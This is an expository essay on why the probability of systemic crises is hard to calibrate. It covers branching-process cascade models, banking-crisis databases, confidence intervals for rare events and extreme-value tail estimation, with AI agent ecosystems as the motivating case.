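# Calibrating models of large cascades when systemic crises are rare

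## Cascades, their sizes and what it means to calibrate a model

A cascade is a chain of failures in which each failure can cause further ones. When a transmission line trips, its current shifts to other lines, some of which may overload and trip as well. When a bank defaults, its creditors take losses, and some may default in turn. The size of a cascade is the number of units that fail, or the loss that results. Most cascades end after one or two failures. Occasionally one becomes a systemic crisis, growing until the whole system stops functioning. The term "systemic crisis" also covers a common shock with the same effect, such as a faulty software update that disables thousands of machines at once without any machine affecting another.

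The direct way to estimate the probability of a cascade that takes down most of a system is to observe many cascades and count those that reach that size. If one cascade in 1,000 does, about ten of 10,000 cascades will, and an estimate from ten events still has a standard error of about a third of its value. Few systems have a record that long. Engineers, regulators and insurers therefore use cascade models, which derive the probability of a large cascade from assumptions about how failures spread. Calibrating such a model means choosing its parameters so that its output matches observations. This is difficult because the most informative observations, the crises themselves, are nearly absent from the record.

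There have been no systemic crises among AI agents. An AI agent is a program that takes actions as well as producing text or predictions. An agent ecosystem consists of many such agents, run by different parties, that affect one another through messages, markets or shared tools. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) develops a mathematical theory of how failures spread through a fleet of agents. Nagaraj and Lee, who both work in the Federal Reserve System, describe their numerical parameters as illustrative and calibration as the central open problem.

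### How one failure becomes many

Suppose four units form a ring: A has links to B and C, and B and C each have a link to D. A unit fails as soon as half of its neighbours have failed. If A fails for some outside reason, B and C each lose one of their two neighbours and fail, and then D fails too. If B and C were sturdier and failed only when both of their neighbours had, A's failure would not spread. Lorenz, Battiston and Schweitzer (2009), in *Systemic Risk in a Unifying Framework for Cascading Processes on Networks*, build a general framework from rules like these and measure systemic risk as the final fraction of failed units. In the ring, that fraction is 1 when B and C are weaker and 1/4 when they are sturdier.

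The links between AI agents carry information. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent can pass on an erroneous output that the next accepts as valid input, so the error spreads unnoticed, often with broader consequences at each step. Agents that run on the same model tend to share blind spots, which makes them less likely to catch one another's mistakes.

Large systems have too many links to follow individually, so modellers often replace them with an average. In a branching process, failures arrive in stages, and each failure in one stage independently causes a random number of failures in the next. The mean of that number is the branching ratio, λ. *An estimator of propagation of cascading failure* (Dobson, Wierzbicki and colleagues, 2006) applies this model to blackouts, using a Poisson distribution (a standard distribution for counts) for the number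 of failures each failure causes.

The mean size of a cascade follows directly. One initial failure causes λ further failures on average, those cause λ² between them, and so on:

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ), for λ below 1.

| λ | Mean cascade size | Standard deviation (Poisson case) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 87 |

The closer λ is to 1, the more a small error in it matters. Moving λ from 0.5 to 0.55 raises the mean cascade size from 2 to 2.2, while moving it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the mean. The standard deviation grows even faster. At λ = 0.9, about four cascades in ten consist of the initial failure alone, and a small number of very large ones pull the average up to 10.

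At λ = 1, each failure causes one more on average, and the sum no longer converges. Every cascade still dies out eventually, but the mean size is infinite if the number of units is unlimited. In a real system, the number of units limits the size. When λ is above 1, a cascade may die out early by chance. Otherwise it grows until it reaches that limit or something else stops it.

Nagaraj and Lee work this out for a large fleet of agents with random links between them. The branching ratio λ, which they write as β, is the average number of links per agent times the probability that a compromise crosses a link. If λ is below 1, an outbreak from a single agent reaches a vanishing share of the fleet. If λ is above 1, the outbreak can reach a share S that solves S = 1 − e^(−λS), and S is also the probability that a randomly chosen starting point sets off such an outbreak. At λ = 1.2, there is a 31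 percent chance of losing 31 percent of the fleet; at λ = 1.5, both figures are 58 percent. Losing more than half requires λ above roughly 1.39. These results are for very large fleets with one starting point. In that setting, an analyst who can say only that λ lies somewhere between 0.9 and 1.5 cannot rule out either a negligible risk or a better-than-even chance of losing most of the fleet.

### Light and heavy tails

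The average size of a cascade is a poor guide to the chance of a very large one. Burkholz and Quackenbush (2021), in *Cascade Size Distributions*, give a toy example of an epidemic among eight people, three in a close group and five in a looser one, with a single contact between the groups. The two people who share that contact have the same total exposure to infection. Vaccinating the one in the larger group gives the lowest average number of infections, but vaccinating the one in the smaller group gives the lowest chance that the outbreak reaches at least three quarters of the network, which is what a planner with few hospital beds would care about.

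The part of a size distribution that covers the largest, rarest events is its tail. In a light tail the probability falls exponentially or faster. If it drops tenfold with every additional 100 failures, for instance, a cascade of more than 1,000 has about one chance in ten billion. A heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential. The most important kind for cascades is the power law,

P(size above x) ∝ x^(−α),

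where the exponent α is the tail index. A smaller α means more frequent giant events. With α = 2, cascades ten times as large are 100 times rarer; with α = 1 they are ten times rarer, and with α = 0.5 only about three times. If the power law continues without limit, the mean is infinite for α of 1 or less and the variance for α of 2 or less.

Branching processes can produce either kind of tail. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, a 2020 paper on cascade models of grids, reports curves for systems of 100,000 and 200,000 nodes. The curves have an exponential cutoff when λ is below 1, follow a power law when λ is 1, and have two separate peaks when λ is above 1, one for small cascades and one for very large ones. At λ = 1, the probability of exactly n failures falls as n to the power −1.5, so the probability of more than n failures has a tail index of 0.5. As λ approaches 1 from below,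 the power law holds over a longer range before the cutoff.

Dobson and colleagues point out that if blackout sizes had an exponential tail, large blackouts would contribute almost nothing to total risk, and an analyst could safely ignore them. Under the power law near λ = 1, large blackouts carry about as much risk as small ones, or more, because their higher cost makes up for their rarity.

### Calibrating, validating, forecasting and bounding

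People often confuse calibrating a model with validating it, forecasting with it, or using it to bound an outcome. An example in the US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) helps to separate them. Experimenters drop a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball from heights of up to 60 metres and time the falls. Their model has two uncertain parameters, the strength of gravity and a friction coefficient. They want to know how long a softball takes to fall 100 metres.

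Calibration finds values of the two parameters that fit the measured times. Trucano, Swiler and colleagues (2006), in *Calibration, validation, and sensitivity analysis*, describe it in its simplest form as adjusting parameters to maximise agreement with experimental data. (Forecasters use the same word for the match between the probabilities they state and the frequencies that follow. That property is forecast calibration, a separate matter.)

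Validation also compares the model with data, to assess how far to trust it for a given purpose. In an out-of-sample test, for example, the experimenters withhold some of the drops, calibrate on the rest, and check how well the model predicts the withheld ones. The National Research Council rejects claims that a model is "validated" unless they state the quantity of interest, the accuracy and the conditions under which they apply. A cascade model that predicts the average number of line outages well may therefore be unvalidated for the chance of a nationwide blackout.

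A forecast uses the model to estimate a value or a probability for something that nobody has yet observed. The softball forecast extrapolates twice, to a new kind of ball and to a new height. A modeller also extrapolates when they calibrate on cascades of a few dozen failures and then compute the chance of one with thousands. A good fit to the small cascades gives no direct evidence about the large ones.

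Bounding means finding limits that the outcome cannot cross under stated assumptions, without choosing best values for the parameters. Before using any measurements, the National Research Council assumes only that gravity is between 8 and 12 metres per second squared and that friction is within a broad range. It notes that this might already be enough to tell whether the softball takes longer than ten seconds to fall. But the bounds can be wide. In another of its examples, a system has 15 components, each with a failure probability between 0.002 and 0.007, and fails if any component does. The system's failure probability is then between 0.03 and 0.10, which may be too wide a range for a decision. Assuming that the 15 probabilities vary independently within their range gives a much narrower interval.

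In a cascade, the most doubtful assumption is that components fail independently. The chance that all of the same 15 components fail together is below 10^(−32) if their failures are independent, but it can be as high as 0.007 if they only ever fail together. Knowing each component's reliability quite well therefore barely narrows the range of possible probabilities for total failure, and any useful bound on the probability of a systemic crisis requires knowing how failures depend on one another.

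### Uncertain parameters and uncertain models

Calibration involves uncertainty about parameters, such as whether λ is 0.9 or 0.95, and about the form of the model, such as whether one constant λ describes the system at all. The National Research Council calls the gap that remains between model and reality even at the best parameter values "model discrepancy", and considers it the hardest part of the subject. More data of the same kind reduce parameter uncertainty but may leave the form of the model as doubtful as before, especially in conditions that the data do not cover.

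Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, analysed ten years of automatic line outages at a North American electric utility, 8,864 outages in 5,227 cascades. Across all stages, each outage led to an average of λ = 0.29 further outages, but λ rose as cascades progressed. It was 0.18 for the initial outages, 0.38 for the next stage and 0.52 for the one after, then levelled off at around 0.75. A constant λ of 0.29 gives the right mean size, about 1.4 outages per initial outage. However, it predicts only about 0.03 outages in the tenth stage after the initial outages over the whole ten years, and the utility recorded 31. A more precise estimate of the average would not have fixed this, but letting λ vary by stage gave a good match to the observed sizes. It remains unclear why λ rises. Each cascade may weaken the grid as it proceeds, or cascades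 may differ from the start, with only those that spread more readily lasting into the late stages.

The rule by which failures spread can matter even more. Lorenz and colleagues compare two versions of a model on the same small network. In the first, a unit weakens as the fraction of its neighbours that have failed rises. In the second, a failed unit divides a fixed load equally among its neighbours. When the best-connected unit fails, every other unit fails under the first rule and none does under the second.

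For AI agents, the form of the model is also uncertain because failures may spread between agents or merely share a cause. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study of how to insure AI agents, report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. One flaw could therefore make many agents fail at once without any agent influencing another. Nagaraj and Lee expect supervisors to have trouble distinguishing interaction from shared weakness. If the available data would look the same under both explanations, the strength of contagion is not identifiable, meaning that no amount of such data could determine it.

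### The argument in five premises

The case against calibrating the chance of a systemic crisis in an agent ecosystem rests on five premises. If all of them hold, an analyst cannot estimate that probability from the record of such ecosystems and has to borrow parameters from elsewhere or settle for bounds. Nuclear insurance is at least one precedent on the other side. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers were rating nuclear incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s despite very limited data, and on-site inspections and dedicated engineering staff probably helped. This precedent is a reason to examine each premise separately.

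1. Systemic crises are few. Even in systems that people have watched for a long time, the record contains only a handful.

2. The parameters of a tail need many extreme events. When λ is close to 1, Dobson and colleagues estimate, it can take on the order of 1,000 to 10,000 blackouts to measure the probability of the larger ones accurately by counting.

3. Smaller events may not substitute for the missing large ones. Dobson and colleagues propose estimating λ from ordinary cascades and computing the tail from it, which takes far fewer observations. The shortcut depends on large cascades spreading in the way the model assumes, and the rise of λ from 0.18 to 0.75 is a reason for caution.

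4. Held-out data cannot check the result. Data withheld from a record with few crises will contain fewer still, perhaps none, so models that disagree widely about the tail can all pass the test.

5. Agent ecosystems have had no systemic crises at all. Trout and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that anomalies among interacting agents had neither persisted for long nor caused catastrophic losses, and that it was too early to speculate about their frequency or severity.

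## How many systemic crises have been observed

Banking is the best field for testing the first premise, that systemic crises are few, because bank failures leave extensive records and several teams of economists have searched them for crises. Laeven and Valencia (2026) count 164 crises worldwide between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases, in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, the latest edition of one of the most widely used lists.

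A count of 164 is still compatible with the premise that systemic crises are rare. Many of the 164 belong to the same few international upheavals, and an analyst who wants the probability of a crisis in one particular country, or in most of the world at once, has far fewer events to work with.

### What counts as a crisis

Laeven and Valencia require two conditions. The banking system must show significant distress, such as runs, losses or liquidations, and the government must respond to significant losses with significant intervention. They treat intervention as significant if the government takes at least three of six measures:

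- freezing deposits or closing the banks temporarily;
- nationalising important banks;
- spending at least 3 percent of GDP on restructuring banks;
- providing liquidity support (emergency lending) of at least 5 percent of deposits and liabilities to non-residents;
- giving significant guarantees on bank liabilities;
- buying assets worth at least 5 percent of GDP from financial institutions.

Severe losses are enough for an episode to count as a systemic crisis, even if the second condition isn't met. Losses are severe if more than 20 percent of loans are nonperforming, if the banks that close hold at least 20 percent of the system's assets, or if restructuring costs the government more than 5 percent of GDP. The definition covers both contagion between banks and common shocks, so a count of crises doesn't show how many were cascades.

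Laeven and Valencia acknowledge that the thresholds rest on judgement, and the US bank failures of 2023 show where that judgement is needed. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew 42 billion dollars, nearly a quarter of its deposits, in a single day. The bank failed, as did Signature Bank and, in May, First Republic. The three banks held 2 percent of US bank deposits. Emergency lending peaked at about 1 percent of US bank liabilities, and restructuring cost the government nothing. These failures clearly do not meet the definition of a systemic crisis.

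Credit Suisse, which failed in the same month, is a closer case. It held 14.2 percent of Swiss banking assets, and the Swiss National Bank lent it 168 billion francs, about a fifth of the country's GDP. The loans came to 4.5 percent of the banking system's liabilities, just under the 5 percent threshold. Laeven and Valencia leave the episode out, and even passing the threshold would have met only one of the three measures required. But their list also includes borderline cases, which miss the definition but come near some of its thresholds. Switzerland in 2008 is one of these, with liquidity support of 4.6 percent and restructuring costs of 1.1 percent of GDP. Other economists could reasonably have added 2023, which would double the Swiss count but hardly change the world total.

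### Where the lists disagree

Other researchers have classified systemic crises differently. *Identifying and dating systemic banking crises* (Chaudron and de Haan, 2014) compares an earlier edition of the Laeven–Valencia list with two others, covering 99 countries from 1976 to 2004. One of the others, by Caprio and colleagues, also identifies systemic crises. This list and the Laeven–Valencia list agree on only 44 percent of the country-years that at least one of them marks as a crisis. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.54, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

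Some of this disagreement is about how long crises last, because Laeven and Valencia count at most five years of any crisis. The lists therefore agree more on how many crises there were than on which years each one covers. For example, one list dates the US savings and loan crisis, in which many mortgage lenders failed, to 1988 to 1991, another to 1984 to 1991, and Laeven and Valencia to 1988 alone. Chaudron and de Haan checked four disputed crises against data on bank failures and judged the Laeven–Valencia dates the most accurate.

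Economists disagree about which events in US history count as financial crises, even though that history is unusually well studied. Hoon, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Financial Crises*, surveyed 25 chronologies of US crises. About a third of all years count as a crisis in at least one chronology, but only seven crises appear in at least half of them. Hoon and colleagues find broad agreement on the largest events, such as the Panic of 1907 and the Great Depression, and much less on local or milder ones. The chronologies are therefore most reliable for the largest crises, which matter most for estimating the tail but are also the fewest.

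Historians may have missed many episodes. Jamilov, König and colleagues (2026), in *Two Centuries of Systemic Bank Runs*, searched 667 sources and found 405 bank runs since 1800, 214 of which are in no earlier crisis list. A run is a narrower event than a banking crisis, and many of these runs stayed small. Of the 339 runs with deposit data, 181 came with a fall in deposits across the country's banking system. Baron warns in *Identifying Banking Crises* that lists based on historical narratives tend to pick out the crises with the worst economic outcomes and miss others that have been forgotten. An analyst who takes the sizes of crises from such a list will overstate the severity of a typical crisis.

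### Crises that arrive together

Banking crises usually hit several countries at around the same time. Laeven and Valencia attribute this to common global or regional shocks, contagion between similar countries and losses that cross borders through banks' foreign exposures. Their timeline has several waves: Latin America in the early 1980s, the former Soviet bloc after the Soviet Union broke up, the "Tequila" crisis that began in Mexico in 1994, the Asian crisis of 1997 and the global financial crisis. Of the 164 episodes, 25 began between 2007 and 2009. A smaller cluster followed the fall in oil prices from late 2014, which weakened banks in Angola, Azerbaijan and Chad, among others.

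The usual formulas for the error of an estimate assume that observations are independent, meaning that one crisis does not change the probability of another. If some shock always struck the same 20 countries together, watching all 20 for 50 years would reveal no more about its frequency than watching one of them. Real crises are less tightly linked, but nobody knows exactly how tightly. In *Banking-Crisis Interventions Across Time and Space*, Metrick and Schmelzing (2021) analysed government responses to 273 crises. They caution that the crises are not independent and that they cannot adjust for this well with the data.

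The episodes also differ in how much output was lost. Laeven and Valencia measure output loss as the gap between actual GDP and its earlier trend, added up over four years and expressed as a percentage of one year's trend GDP. The median loss is 31.75 percent in high-income countries and 10.8 percent in low- and middle-income ones. Individual losses range from zero, in dozens of cases, to 143 percent for Kuwait after 1982. Laeven and Valencia point out that other shocks contribute to these figures, so a banking crisis may not have caused all of the loss recorded around it.

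A size distribution fitted to all the losses would therefore mix at least two populations. Splitting the sample by income makes each group more uniform but leaves fewer crises in each. Many of the crises in the high-income group date from 2008, so that group's high median loss may partly reflect the severity of one global crisis.

### Rescues cut crises short

Governments rarely let a banking crisis unfold without intervening. In the crises that Laeven and Valencia record, liquidity support peaked at a median of 20 percent of deposits and foreign liabilities. They credit early intervention with stopping the US runs of 2023 from becoming systemic, and the speedy takeover of Credit Suisse with avoiding potentially significant spillovers. The recorded size of a crisis therefore includes the effect of any rescue, and crises that a rescue prevented are not on the list.

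To find such cases, Metrick and Schmelzing searched for interventions, from a cash disbursement in Rome in the year 33 to measures taken in 2019. They combined four major chronologies into a list of 456 recognised crises, then found another 455 episodes in which a government had intervened but none of the four recorded a crisis. Some of these "candidate" crises may be real ones that historians overlooked, and in others the intervention may have prevented one. Over the following five years, GDP per person fell short of its trend by a cumulative 17.6 percent after recognised crises and 9.2 percent after candidates, both relative to years without a crisis. The candidates may have been milder from the start, so the difference between these figures does not measure how much output the interventions saved.

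Jamilov and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In their data, bank runs are less likely to become systemic in countries with deposit insurance or a central bank. Output losses were up to 4.3 percentage points smaller in systemic runs where banks received liquidity support or guarantees. They do not claim that the policies caused the difference. Governments choose when to intervene, and those able to pay for a rescue may have stronger economies anyway.

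A modeller who ignores rescues can badly underestimate how strongly failures spread. Suppose that the branching ratio λ is 0.95, so that the mean cascade without intervention has 20 failures, but the authorities stop every cascade after its fifth stage of further failures. The mean size falls to

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁵ ≈ 5.3.

A modeller who sees only the average of 5.3 and applies the formula 1/(1 − λ) will conclude that λ is 0.81. The resulting model reproduces the past average, but when the authorities are too slow or run out of money, the mean cascade is almost four times as large as the model predicts.

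If interventions only reduce losses, an analyst who knows when each rescue took place can treat the recorded size as a lower limit on the size without intervention, and estimate λ from the stages before the rescue. The banking lists give dates only by year or month, which is too coarse when a run lasts a few days.

### What two crises reveal about frequency

Laeven and Valencia list two systemic banking crises in the United States in the 56 years from 1970 to 2025. One began in 2007 and the other, which they class as borderline, in 1988. The simple estimate of their frequency is one crisis every 28 years.

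To see how uncertain this is, assume that crises arrive independently of one another and at a constant rate. The number of crises in the period then has a Poisson distribution,

P(k crises) = e^(−m) m^k / k!,

where m is the expected number over the 56 years. A 95 percent confidence interval contains the values of m that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. Its lower limit is the value at which two or more crises would have had only a 2.5 percent chance, which is 0.24. Its upper limit is the value at which two or fewer would have had only a 2.5 percent chance, which is 7.2. Dividing 56 years by these limits gives anything from one crisis in about 230 years to one in 8.

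| Crises in 56 years | Simple estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one in 56 years | one in 10 to one in 2,200 years |
| 2 | one in 28 years | one in 8 to one in 230 years |
| 3 | one in 19 years | one in 6 to one in 90 years |
| 5 | one in 11 years | one in 5 to one in 35 years |

With so few crises, including or excluding one disputed event greatly changes which frequencies an analyst can rule out. An analyst who excludes the borderline case of 1988 has one crisis and cannot rule out a frequency of one in 2,200 years. An analyst who includes both 1988 and the bank failures of 2023 has three crises and can rule out anything rarer than about one in 90 years.

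The last row of the table applies to the five international waves. If we treat each wave as one event and assume that waves arrive independently, the data are consistent with average rates from one wave every 5 years to one every 35. Most of the five were regional, however. Laeven and Valencia single out the 2008 crisis for how many countries it affected and how many of those were rich. If it is the only global crisis of the period, the first row applies.

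A longer record narrows the interval, but slowly. Kenny, Lennard and Turner, in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Banking Crises*, find that the United Kingdom had a banking crisis about once every 32 years between 1750 and 1938, or around six in total. Six crises in 189 years are consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from one every 14 years to one every 86 years. Applying even that interval to the future assumes that the system is stationary, with the same rate in 1750, in 1938 and today. Evidence from other countries counts against this. According to Jamilov and colleagues, bank runs around the world became more frequent until the Second World War, were much rarer between 1940 and 1970, and became more frequent again from 1980 to 2010.

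### Does pooling countries solve the problem?

Economists usually deal with a short national record by combining many countries. Danielsson, in *The one-in-a-thousand-day problem*, uses the 2018 edition of the Laeven–Valencia database to put the frequency of systemic crises at one every 43 years for a typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The 2026 edition gives a similar result. It has 46 episodes for the 38 current members, or one per country every 46 years. (This counts all 56 years for every member, although several became independent states only in the early 1990s.)

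If the 46 episodes were independent and every member had the same underlying rate, the 95 percent interval would run from one crisis every 35 years to one every 63. That would be much narrower than the interval for the United States alone and precise enough for many purposes.

But 20 of the 46 episodes began in 2007 or 2008. When events arrive in clusters, a common way to gauge how much information they hold is to calculate an effective number of independent events,

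n = (m₁ + m₂ + …)² / (m₁² + m₂² + …),

where m₁, m₂ and so on are the sizes of the clusters. With one cluster of 20 and 26 separate crises, this is 46² / (20² + 26), or about 5. The standard error of the estimated frequency rises from 15 percent of its value to about 45 percent. Even this is optimistic, because it treats the 26 other crises as unrelated, and they include those of Finland, Norway and Sweden, which all began in 1991. The average itself also leans heavily on one event. Without the 2007–08 episodes, it would be one crisis per country every 82 years.

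Pooling also requires that the countries be alike. Van den Berg, Candelon and Urbain (2008) question the common assumption in early-warning models that the same factors cause crises everywhere, and suggest sorting countries into similar groups first (*A cautious note on the use of panel models*). The OECD record has too few crises to show whether members differ in their underlying rates. Chile has had two crises since 1970 and Canada none, but chance alone could easily produce that difference.

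Pooling countries therefore helps in estimating the frequency of national crises, though less than the raw count suggests. It helps much less in estimating the size of a global crisis. Output losses in the 20 OECD episodes of 2007–08 ranged from zero in Switzerland to 108 percent of GDP in Ireland, and this range is useful evidence of how a global crisis affects different countries. For the total size of a global crisis, however, all 20 episodes are parts of a single observation. Adding more countries would describe 2008 in more detail but would not show how often a crisis hits twice as many countries. Only further global crises could show that, and estimating a distribution of sizes takes more of them than estimating a frequency does.

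Analysts can also pool smaller units within one country. Hoon and colleagues identify 1,565 cases since 1870 in which a US state was in financial distress in a given year, compared with seven nationwide crises. The state-level cases are mostly milder. State output falls by about 4 percent in the year after local distress, compared with roughly 14 percent at the low point after a nationwide crisis. The smaller events are informative about the large ones only if both spread in the same way.

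Pooling may help even less for agent ecosystems. Countries have their own banks, regulators and often currencies, so some shocks stay within one country and produce separate observations. AI agents have fewer such boundaries, and most of them run on models from three companies, so one flaw could disable agents at thousands of firms on the same day. Together, those failures would provide only one observation of how often such flaws occur.

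## Estimating the tail from a few extreme events

Extreme-value theory is the statistics of events larger than those on record. Engineers use it to set the height of flood defences, and insurers to price cover for the largest claims. Its central theorem gives one formula for the sizes of extreme events in a very wide range of systems, so an analyst can extrapolate beyond the largest observed event without knowing what causes extreme events. If the method worked with only a few of them, the shortage of systemic crises would matter much less.

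### Exceedances over a high threshold

The theory ignores most of the data and keeps only the exceedances, the observations above a high threshold u. Suppose first that sizes follow an exact power law with tail index α. The chance that an exceedance passes the threshold by more than y is then

P(size above u + y) / P(size above u) = (1 + y/u)^(−α).

If the tail is exponential instead, the same calculation gives e^(−y/β), where β is the mean excess over the threshold. The generalized Pareto distribution covers both cases:

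P(excess above y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

The scale β is in the same units as the losses, and doubling it doubles every excess. The shape ξ determines how slowly the tail falls. When ξ is positive, the probability falls as y to the power −1/ξ once y is large, so ξ = 1/α. If β also equals u/α, the formula is the exact power law. As ξ approaches 0, the formula becomes the exponential one. When ξ is negative, sizes have an upper limit at β/|ξ| above the threshold.

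With β fixed at 1 million euros, the shape alone makes an enormous difference to the largest losses:

| ξ | α | Chance of an excess over 10 million | Chance of an excess over 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (exponential) | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.8% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 22% | 7% |

If exceedances settle into a fixed pattern at high thresholds, raising the threshold further can only rescale that pattern. The generalized Pareto distribution is the only family with this property, which is why the formula is so general. Cirillo and Taleb (2016) explain in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* that moving the threshold from u to a higher value v leaves ξ unchanged and changes β to β + ξ(v − u). In the mid-1970s, Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved that exceedances approach the generalized Pareto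 form for practically all the continuous distributions in common use.

To get the overall probability of a loss above a given level, the analyst multiplies the formula by the share of observations that exceed the threshold. To get a yearly frequency, they multiply it instead by the number of exceedances per year, which is also uncertain when crises are few.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem holds in the limit of high thresholds, and nobody knows in advance how high a threshold has to be. In a Poisson branching process with λ = 0.95, for example, the power law with α = 0.5 holds only up to several hundred failures. Extrapolating it would imply that 10 percent of the cascades with more than 100 failures also exceed 10,000, but in the model fewer than one in ten million do. When λ is above 1, extrapolation underestimates the probability of very large cascades, because they form a separate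 group that a fit to exceedances from the small cascades misses.

The usual standard errors also require independent observations, but bank losses, like banking crises, often cluster. Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2015), in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, point to careless mortgage lending before 2008, a single widespread practice that later led to many legal claims. The standard models treat each claim as an unrelated event.

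The system must also be stationary. Ames and colleagues note that after a large loss, banks across the industry try to close the gap that allowed it, so the loss may overstate the remaining risk. The problem is worse for an agent ecosystem because developers replace their models so often that a record long enough to contain many exceedances would cover several quite different systems.

### The Hill estimator and its error

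Suppose that the threshold is high enough for the power law to hold and that k independent observations exceed it. The most common estimate of α comes from a method that Bruce Hill published in 1975. For each exceedance, the analyst takes the logarithm of its ratio to the threshold. The estimate is one divided by the average of these logarithms:

α̂ = k / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)].

This works because the logarithms of power-law exceedances follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The standard error of the estimate is approximately α/√k. *Keep It Real* (2017) applies both formulas to bank losses, but uses the exponent α + 1 because it describes the probability density.

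With 20 exceedances and an estimated tail exponent α of 1.5, the standard error is 1.5/√20, or about 0.34, and the 95 percent interval runs from 0.84 to 2.16. At the lower end the mean loss is infinite, and at the upper end both the mean and the variance are finite. The chance that an exceedance is more than 100 times the threshold is 100^(−α), which ranges from about 2 percent at the lower end to 0.005 percent at the upper end, a factor of more than 400.

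| Exceedances | 95% interval for α | Chance of exceeding 100 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.84 to 2.16 | 2% to 0.005% |
| 100 | 1.21 to 1.79 | 0.4% to 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 1.41 to 1.59 | 0.15% to 0.07% |

When the estimate is 1.5, ruling out both an infinite mean and a finite variance takes about 35 exceedances. Estimating the probability in the last column to within a factor of two either way takes about 380. Extrapolating further beyond the threshold requires more exceedances.

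The formula α/√k is a large-sample approximation, but this matters little here. In *Operational Risk Models and Maximum Likelihood Estimation Error for Small Sample-Sizes*, Larsen (2015) simulated small samples from several loss distributions and found that the approximation worked well for the power law. With 20 exceedances, the exact interval is 0.92 to 2.23, which still includes values that imply an infinite mean and values that imply a finite variance. With only five exceedances, the number of international waves of banking crises between 1970 and 2025, it runs from about a third of the estimate to twice the estimate.

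These intervals assume a power-law tail. An analyst who fits the full generalized Pareto distribution must also estimate β, which raises the standard error of ξ from ξ/√k to (1 + ξ)/√k. In the example with 20 exceedances, ξ is 0.67 and its 95 percent interval runs from −0.06 to 1.40. The data are compatible with anything from an exponential tail to one with an infinite mean.

### Choosing the threshold

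Lowering the threshold makes the estimate more precise because it includes more exceedances. But it also includes ordinary events for which the power law may not hold, and these can bias the estimate.

A lognormal distribution shows how the two errors trade off. If losses are lognormal, their logarithms follow a bell curve, and their tail is heavier than an exponential but lighter than any power law. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (Shevchenko and Peters, 2013) uses a lognormal in which the logarithms have a standard deviation of 2. Suppose an analyst has 10,000 losses from this distribution, applies the Hill estimator at three thresholds, and uses each result to estimate the chance that a loss exceeds a certain very high level. The true chance is 1 in 25,000.

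| Threshold | Exceedances | Typical estimate of α | Bias in the estimated chance | Sampling error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 500 | 1.2 | 5 times too high | factor of 1.6 |
| Top 1% | 100 | 1.5 | 2 times too high | factor of 2.6 |
| Top 0.1% | 10 | 1.8 | 1.1 times too high | factor of 7 |

The lowest threshold gives the narrowest interval, but the true value lies well outside it. The highest threshold removes most of the bias but leaves only ten exceedances. An analyst with 200 losses rather than 10,000 would have ten exceedances at the top 5 percent, so the estimate would have both the large bias and the large sampling error.

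Analysts often plot the estimate against the number of exceedances and look for a range where it stays level. But in the lognormal case, the estimate drifts so slowly that a short stretch of the plot can look level. Cirillo and Taleb mention simpler rules, such as taking the top 5 percent, which they consider adequate for loss distributions. Statistical tests can also help, but they have little power to detect a wrong threshold when there are few exceedances.

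### Operational losses at banks

Banks have tried these methods on a large scale for operational risk, which is the risk of losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from external events. Such losses can come from fraud, legal penalties and computer failures. In 1995, for example, one trader bankrupted Barings Bank by losing about 827 million pounds.

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, sets international standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses. Its Basel II standards allowed banks to use their own models to calculate their capital for operational risk, and US regulators required the largest banks to do so. The capital had to cover the 99.9 percent annual loss, the amount that a bank's total losses would exceed in only one year out of 1,000. Ames and colleagues note that many banks had at most 10 or 15 years of data.

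Most banks modelled the number of losses per year and the size of each loss separately, then combined the two by simulation. They usually used a Poisson distribution for the number, which caused little trouble. Choosing a size distribution was much harder because the capital depended mainly on the single worst loss.

Moscadelli, in *The modelling of operational risk*, analysed more than 47,000 losses that 89 banks had reported to the Basel Committee in 2002. The generalized Pareto distribution fitted the largest losses well, and better than the distributions insurers traditionally use. Cirillo and Taleb report that the estimate of ξ was above 1 in six of the eight business lines, with a maximum of 1.39 in commercial banking, and was 0.98 in retail brokerage and 0.85 in asset management. The corresponding values of α = 1/ξ range from 0.72 to 1.18, which imply an infinite variance in every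 line and an infinite mean in six. Even with this much data, only three of the six estimates above 1 were significantly above 1 at the 95 percent level.

Pooling data across banks may have made the tails look heavier than they are at any one bank, because a mixture of large and small banks can have a wider spread of losses than any of its members. According to *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010), studies of individual banks point to a finite mean and an infinite variance, whereas the pooled data may not have a finite mean.

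### When the mean is infinite

If α is 1 or less, the average of the recorded losses does not converge. However many losses have been recorded, a new one can be large enough to change the average substantially.

Diversification also fails in infinite-mean models, as Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006) point out in *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*. Suppose a bank has two independent business lines with the same power-law tail. The total is about twice as likely as one line to exceed a very high level, so the 99.9 percent loss grows by a factor of about 2^(1/α). With α = 2, this factor is 1.4, and the combined bank needs less capital than the two lines would separately. With α = 0.72, the lowest of the values from Moscadelli's data, it is 2.6, and the combined bank needs more.

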